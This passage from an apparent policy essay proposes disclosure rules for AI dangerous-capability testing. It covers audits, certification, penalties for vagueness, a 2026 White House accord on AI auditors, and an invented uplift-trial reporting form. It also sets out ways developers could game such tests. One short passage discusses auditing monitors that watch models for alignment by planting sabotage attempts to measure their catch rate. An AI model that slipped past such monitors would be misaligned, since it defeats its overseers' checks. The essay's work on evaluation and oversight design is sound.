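The result for illness hasn't held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended and corrected the hospital data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced its cards. Illness then fell as the outbreak faded. The same method produced an equally large "effect" in other southern Californian counties, which hadn't changed their grading.

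The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because inspectors knew that a score of 89 would now put a B in the window. After the cards arrived, scores bunched at 90. Presumably some restaurants cleaned up just enough to earn an A, and some inspectors overlooked a point or two. In an earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose.

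The cards made omissions visible because a customer could notice before ordering that a window had no card. When an AI company declines to take part in Stanford's index, customers have no comparable place to notice its absence. App stores and cloud platforms could show a grade next to each model, but nobody has yet established what an inspector should measure, and a grade based on the wrong tests would give companies a strong reason to improve the wrong thing.

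### Random audits and signatures

Inspecting everything is expensive, so regulators often check a random sample. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment on village road projects in Indonesia. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. To measure this, engineers dug into the finished roads and estimated what they had really cost.

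Random audits are much better at catching widespread deception than at catching a single hidden failure. Suppose an auditor picks five of a template's hundred fields at random and compares the answers with the company's internal records. If 20 answers are false, the auditor has about a 68% chance of picking at least one of them. If only two are false, the chance is 10%. A company with a single alarming result would probably take that risk, so an auditor should always check the fields for the most important safety tests and pick the rest at random.

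It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers then assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether independence or the repeat measurements had the larger effect.

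A law could require a named executive to certify that a safety report includes every test of a certain kind, which would cost much less than an audit. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company to certify its financial reports. Someone who wilfully certifies a false one risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison.

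The signature matters because of the liability it carries, since there is little evidence that signing makes people more honest. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar, Gino and colleagues, 2012) reported that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed at the top. In 2020 the same researchers failed to reproduce the effect in a larger study. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021, after others found evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments.

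An executive who must sign that a report is complete "to the best of my knowledge" also has a reason not to ask the engineers about failed tests, because signing is safest for someone who doesn't know of any. The signed statement should therefore cover how the executive checked for completeness as well as the result, for example by naming the teams they asked for test records.

### The penalty for candour

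Harsher penalties for false statements can reduce the number of true ones. Suppose a company is deciding how to fill in a field for a safety test. Publishing the real figure gains it 2 points of reputation, but the figure has a 5% chance of being wrong through an honest mistake, and the penalty for a false statement is 100 points. Leaving the field blank loses 4 points. A vague answer earns nothing if it goes unnoticed, and scorers catch only a quarter of vague answers, which they treat as blanks.

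| Answer | Expected result | Result if the fine doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Real figure | 2 − 5% × 100 = −3 | −8 |
| Blank | −4 | −4 |
| Vague answer | −25% × 4 = −1 | −1 |

The honest company chooses the vague answer. Doubling the fine makes candour even less attractive than leaving the field blank, while a vague answer is just as safe as before. If F is the fine and q is the share of vague answers that scorers catch, the company publishes the real figure only when:

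2 − 0.05F > −4q, so F < 40 + 80q

If scorers catch a quarter of vague answers, the fine for a false answer has to stay below 60 or the company will prefer to be vague, but if they catch nine in ten, the fine can rise to just under 112. So a regulator that wants to punish falsehoods severely must first become good at recognising vagueness.

American securities law has the same imbalance, since investors can sue over a half-truth but not over pure silence. Buyers treat disclosure just as unfairly if they avoid OpenAI's image classifier because its card reports 61.3% and choose a rival that has published nothing.

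One solution is to punish mistakes less when a company corrects them quickly. OpenAI changed its scores on a health test after finding that it had set the test up wrongly. A rule that treated every correction as proof of a false statement would encourage companies to leave their errors uncorrected. American aviation has long encouraged pilots to report their own mistakes. They can send reports to NASA, which removes their names before adding the reports to its database. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

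Companies could abuse leniency too, by publishing a flattering figure at launch, collecting the sales and quietly correcting the figure later. The protection should end if the company knew about the error or waited too long to correct it. The correction should also appear wherever the original figure did. GRI already tries to ensure this by allowing no excuse for omitting changes to earlier figures.

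Templates can also give full credit for an honest bad answer, as the Nature study did when a paper stated that nobody had concealed the treatment. Scorers then no longer penalise candour, but customers still do. Only a rule that applies to every competitor can remove the customers' penalty, because customers can then compare 61.3% with another figure instead of a blank.

### Small developers and dangerous details

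Most of these remedies have fixed costs, which are hardest on small organisations. If the cleaner steel plant paid €9,000 a year for verification, it would have to export 300 tonnes to Europe in 2026 to break even, because it saves €30 on each tonne. A smaller plant that is equally clean but exports less than that will accept the default and look dirtier than it is.

The EU exempts anyone who imports less than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year, which spares about 90% of importers and still covers roughly 99% of the emissions. A similar exemption for AI would be riskier, because the harm from steel grows with the number of tonnes, while a small company, or one person on Hugging Face, can release a model that helps someone make a weapon. California's safety law bases its thresholds on both computing power and revenue, which excuses small firms from its most demanding fields.

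A fairer system might give everyone a short form and require a longer one only for models with worrying abilities. A small developer that adapts somebody else's model could cite the original safety results and test only what it changed. Such developers shouldn't be fined for answering "not tested", or many will learn to write something vague instead. Large companies can afford the test, so their penalty for the same answer should be higher than the cost of running it.

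Some details shouldn't be public, such as a method for getting past the checks on DNA orders, but leaving them out of every document would prevent anyone from examining the test. Under California's redaction rule, the developer keeps the unredacted original, but a stronger rule would send it to a regulator immediately. The Food and Drug Administration already accepts confidential files from companies that supply ingredients to drug makers. The agency can read how an ingredient is made when it reviews the finished drug, without revealing the process to the drug maker.

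Confidential filing works only if outsiders know the filing exists, and Google wouldn't confirm whether one existed for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A regulator could publish a receipt with the date, the model and the kind of test. The developer could also publish a hash of its file, a short string that a program computes from the contents. If anyone later changed a single figure, the file would no longer match the published hash.

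Companies would be tempted to file embarrassing results as dangerous ones. The regulator would need experts to read a sample of the files and the power to publish whatever didn't belong there. It would also need excellent security, since thieves would want a collection of every developer's most hazardous findings.

### The White House accord and its auditors

Several of these remedies appear in a voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties,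 though Trump called it morally binding.

It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for their technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date applies to the auditors' own work.

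The companies can therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. The standards are internal, so a company could also write undemanding ones and pass easily. Outsiders will be able to tell whether a company has named an auditor by New Year, but naming one is the easiest part of the promise to keep.

The accord also doesn't say who may act as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it sets no qualifications, doesn't define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest. A firm might assess controls it helped design, or agree to leave out the biggest risks, and customers could mistake its narrow report for general approval. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties, methods and exclusions, and to face independent quality review. She also warns that smaller developers may not be able to afford the process. Her own company sells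 these assessments, so stricter rules might bring it business, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that her concern about independence is justified. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commercial auditor argues that rules would also stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

Even a well-qualified and independent auditor needs a claim to check. The White House statement describes controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas". An auditor can confirm that a monitor exists, that somebody switched it on and that staff read its alerts. The auditor can't confirm that it works, because the statement doesn't specify how much misbehaviour the monitor should catch.

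An auditor could test the claim, from the earlier example, that a monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts. If the auditor planted 100 new attempts and the monitor caught only 88, that would be strong evidence against the claim, because a monitor that really caught 95% would do that badly less than 1% of the time. The auditor could also report the 88% catch rate to the board, which would be far more useful than an opinion that the controls were adequate.

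Before anyone agrees on such claims, auditors could ask each company for a list of every safety test it ran on a model, including abandoned ones, and compare the list with the published results. Unless companies exclude the question from the audit, this would show whether they leave out their worst results or never run the tests.

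## A worked template for reporting a dangerous-capability test

"We evaluated biological risk and found it acceptable." This sentence is boilerplate, and no test result would contradict it.

A more useful report would say whether the model helps a novice do hazardous laboratory work beyond what an ordinary web search allows, which researchers call uplift. They measure it by giving some novices the model and others only the internet, then comparing how many in each group complete a safe stand-in for the hazardous task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests that the report state the people, the task, the AI they used, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period. A claim that can't be stated this way usually goes beyond what the study supports.

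*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, held in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

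The researchers registered the trial on a public website before it began. They lowered the threshold for success in one task after the trial ended but before they knew which participants had used the models. The paper reports this change, so readers can judge whether it matters.

### Proposals to register AI tests in advance

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues want all evaluators of AI systems to write down their goals and plan, publish them with a time stamp, run the test and then explain any departure from the plan. They complain that the leading developers don't disclose in their system cards whether they ran other tests and left them out.

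So far, hardly anyone seems to register AI tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results in a structured format that includes a field for a link to a registered plan. That field was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though software filled in most of the records from existing sources and may have missed some plans. The format shows readers what is missing but imposes no penalty for leaving it out. When developers and outsiders both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders gave 16.6% of them.

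Few of the new formats suit a trial with human participants. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary for evaluations in general. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers whether a developer registered in advance what would prove its conclusion wrong, but it is mainly for benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), written by representatives of ten governments, leaves out uplift trials. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cover uplift trials, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves a study.

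A developer can also prove when it set a threshold while keeping its plan private. Manifund's *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* is a fundraising page for software that computes a hash of the plan and has an independent service time-stamp the hash. The software's maker read 29 published case studies from a Singaporean testing programme and could work out the rule for passing in only three. The maker has a financial interest in finding a problem. One assurance firm objected that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing.

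### A form for one trial

The form below is an invented example for a single uplift trial, and no company or regulator uses it. Where the form allows a blank, whoever fills it in must state the type of omission. Any other unanswered field, or a vague answer, receives a penalty default, which is an assumed answer that counts against them.

| Field | Accepted answer | Permitted reason for a blank | What readers should otherwise assume | Who can check |
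|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test identifier | Registry number, dated before the first session | None | The developer chose the test after seeing the result | Anyone, in the registry |
| 2. Threshold | A number, and what happens if the result crosses it | No agreed threshold exists | The test can't clear the model | Anyone, in the registered plan |
| 3. Model version and effort | Exact version, effort setting, safeguards on or off | None | Safeguards on, effort low | An outside tester with access to that version |
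| 4. Participants | Number in each group, including dropouts | None | Too few to show anything | An auditor, from attendance records |
| 5. Comparison group | What the other group could use | None | There was no comparison group | An auditor, from the trial records |
| 6. Result | Success rate in each group, and the difference with a 95% interval | Trial unfinished, with a due date | The result crossed the threshold | A statistician with the data |
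| 7. Outside tester | Name, scope, length of access, right to publish | No outside test, with the reason | Nobody outside checked | The named tester |
| 8. Tests planned but not run | Registry number and reason for each, or "none" | None | The developer dropped a test it expected to fail | Anyone for registered tests, an auditor for others |
| 9. Evidence | Who holds the full records, and for how long | None | The records don't exist | The named holder |

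The effort setting in field 3 controls how much a model reasons before it answers. A model may look harmless because it was tested at low effort or because its safeguards make it refuse. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends reporting results with and without safeguards. It also recommends treating any result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since a determined user may get more out of the model than the testers did.

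Field 6 requires an interval because a single percentage can mislead. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model with 87 correct answers isn't clearly better. Even an interval may not be enough for a small laboratory trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers should also consider what they observed, such as where participants got stuck. The form could include those observations, but they would be much harder to score.

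### Two developers fill it in

Both developers and all their numbers are invented.

| Field | Candid developer | Evasive developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test identifier | Trial 0147, registered five weeks before the first session | "Part of our ongoing biosecurity programme" (vague) |
| 2. Threshold | Strict safeguards unless the top of the interval is below 15 percentage points | "No significant increase in risk" (vague) |
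| 3. Model version and effort | Release version, highest effort (vague, because it omits the safeguards) | "A recent version with suitable settings" (vague) |
| 4. Participants | 100 with the model, 100 without | 12 with the model, 12 without |
| 5. Comparison group | Internet search without AI tools | Internet search without AI tools |
| 6. Result | 31% against 22%, a difference of 9 points (−3 to 21) | "No meaningful uplift" (vague) |
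| 7. Outside tester | Blank: no outside group had a laboratory free before release | "Independent experts provided feedback" (vague) |
| 8. Tests planned but not run | Trial 0148, a longer task, cancelled for lack of laboratory time | "We continually refine our testing" (vague) |
| 9. Evidence | National AI safety institute, for ten years | "Stored securely in line with best practice" (vague) |

| Scoring rule | Candid developer | Evasive developer |
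|---|---|---|
| Any answer counts | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Vague answers count as blank | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Scoring by simple completeness ranks the evasive developer first because it wrote something in every box. The stricter rule reverses the ranking, though it also deducts a point from the candid developer for not saying whether the safeguards were on. Until it does, readers should assume they were on, and that without them the model could help a novice more than the trial suggests.

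The scores measure disclosure, and the candid developer's result isn't reassuring. The margin of error on its 9-point difference is:

1.96 × √(31 × 69 ÷ 100 + 22 × 78 ÷ 100) ≈ 12 points

The true effect could be as high as 21 points, so the developer's own rule requires strict safeguards. With the same success rates, the test would have needed about 412 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 15 points.

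The evasive developer's threshold is much easier to meet, because a small trial rarely finds a significant difference. If six of twelve novices had succeeded with the model and three of twelve without it, the success rate would have doubled, but a difference at least that large in the model's favour would occur by chance about 20% of the time. The developer could therefore still report no significant increase. Under the candid developer's rule, a trial of the same size would fail even if three people succeeded in each group, because the interval would reach about 35 points.

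The defaults alone give the candid developer little reward. Readers should assume that the evasive developer's result crossed its threshold, so a regulator applying the form would require strict safeguards from both developers. To reward candour, the regulator would have to treat evasion more harshly, for example by ordering an outside trial at the evasive developer's expense.

### Ways to cheat

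A developer can hide the model's help by choosing a task so easy that nearly everyone succeeds with a search engine, or so hard that nearly everyone fails. Either way, the two groups will look alike. Something like the second case happened to Hong and colleagues by accident. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, far above what they found. Measured as the form requires, their difference was −1.4 points, with an interval from about −9 to 6. The whole interval is below the candid developer's limit of 15, so the trial would have cleared the models even though it was too hard for almost everyone.

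To prevent this, the threshold field should also include a range for the comparison group's success rate, such as 15% to 60%, outside which the trial counts as inconclusive. The candid developer's 22% falls within this range, but the real trial's 6.6% doesn't, which fits the researchers' warning that low completion rates limit what they can conclude. A developer could still choose a task of medium difficulty that has little to do with the real danger, so biologists would have to review the task before the trial, and they might disagree.

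Another trick is to register many trials and report the best one. Suppose that a model's true effect is exactly 15 points, so it shouldn't pass. A single trial would wrongly clear it about 2.5% of the time. With five independent trials, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.975⁵ ≈ 12%

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI systems that do research, has a rule that would help. Each audit gets a share of a fixed error budget in advance and uses up that share once it starts, even if nobody finishes the audit. A developer that registered five trials would have to divide the 2.5% among them, leaving 0.5% each. Each trial would then need a 99% interval instead of a 95% one, which makes passing harder. The developer would also have to publish all five results, because registration gives weak protection if the outcomes aren't disclosed, as *Principles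 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns. Time-stamped hashes aren't enough on their own, because a developer could seal ten plans with different thresholds and reveal only the one it met. The registry must therefore show how many plans each developer has filed.

Private rehearsals are harder to stop. A developer can try several tasks without registering them, then register only one on which the model gives little help. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests a partial remedy for a similar problem. Researchers who use a language model to analyse data can reword their instructions until it produces the result they want. Under the proposal, they must fix their method in advance and run it on the next eligible model released, which they can't have rehearsed on.

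The study tested this on two questions with known answers, using 20 models. On one question, 73.9% of the methods that had produced a false result on one model failed to do so on the next. On the other, 72.7% failed. The figure was still at least 60% when the cheat could choose which method to register. A developer could similarly register its uplift trial before it finishes training the model. But about a quarter of the rigged methods still produced a false result on the next model, and a task chosen to make one model look unhelpful may well do the same for its successor. The study didn't involve safety tests or laboratory work.

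A developer could claim that every field is confidential, so the form doesn't allow confidentiality as a reason for leaving one blank. A success rate or the number of participants doesn't help anyone make a weapon, but details of the task might, and those belong in the records named in field 9. ISED likewise recommends sharing sensitive details only with trusted bodies such as governments, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* would add a public statement from whoever received them. A record holder without expertise or independence could still let a bad test through.

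Even the registry could reveal something dangerous. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* raises the possibility that if researchers leave out hazardous projects, a novice might find them by looking for the gaps. It doubts this argument, which would count against any clear overview of a field. It also says that researchers shouldn't have to publish dangerous results just because they registered the experiment, and that not publishing might itself reveal something. Giving each entry a neutral title such as "Trial 0147" and keeping the plan in a sealed file would help.

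A developer might also split a release to avoid the trial. Suppose the rules require a new trial whenever a model's score on a biology benchmark rises by 10 points. A developer could release three updates that add 4 points each, a total of 12, without triggering one. The rules should require comparing each update with the last version that went through a trial, so that the third update triggers a new one. They should also set a maximum time between trials, in case the benchmark misses an improvement.

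The rule must state which releases it covers. Thomas and colleagues advise researchers to define eligible models precisely enough that an outsider can decide whether any new release qualifies, and to plan for entirely new model families. Otherwise a developer could rename an update and argue that the rule doesn't cover it. Even a precise rule about releases wouldn't cover a model that the company uses only internally, which its own staff might misuse or a thief might steal.
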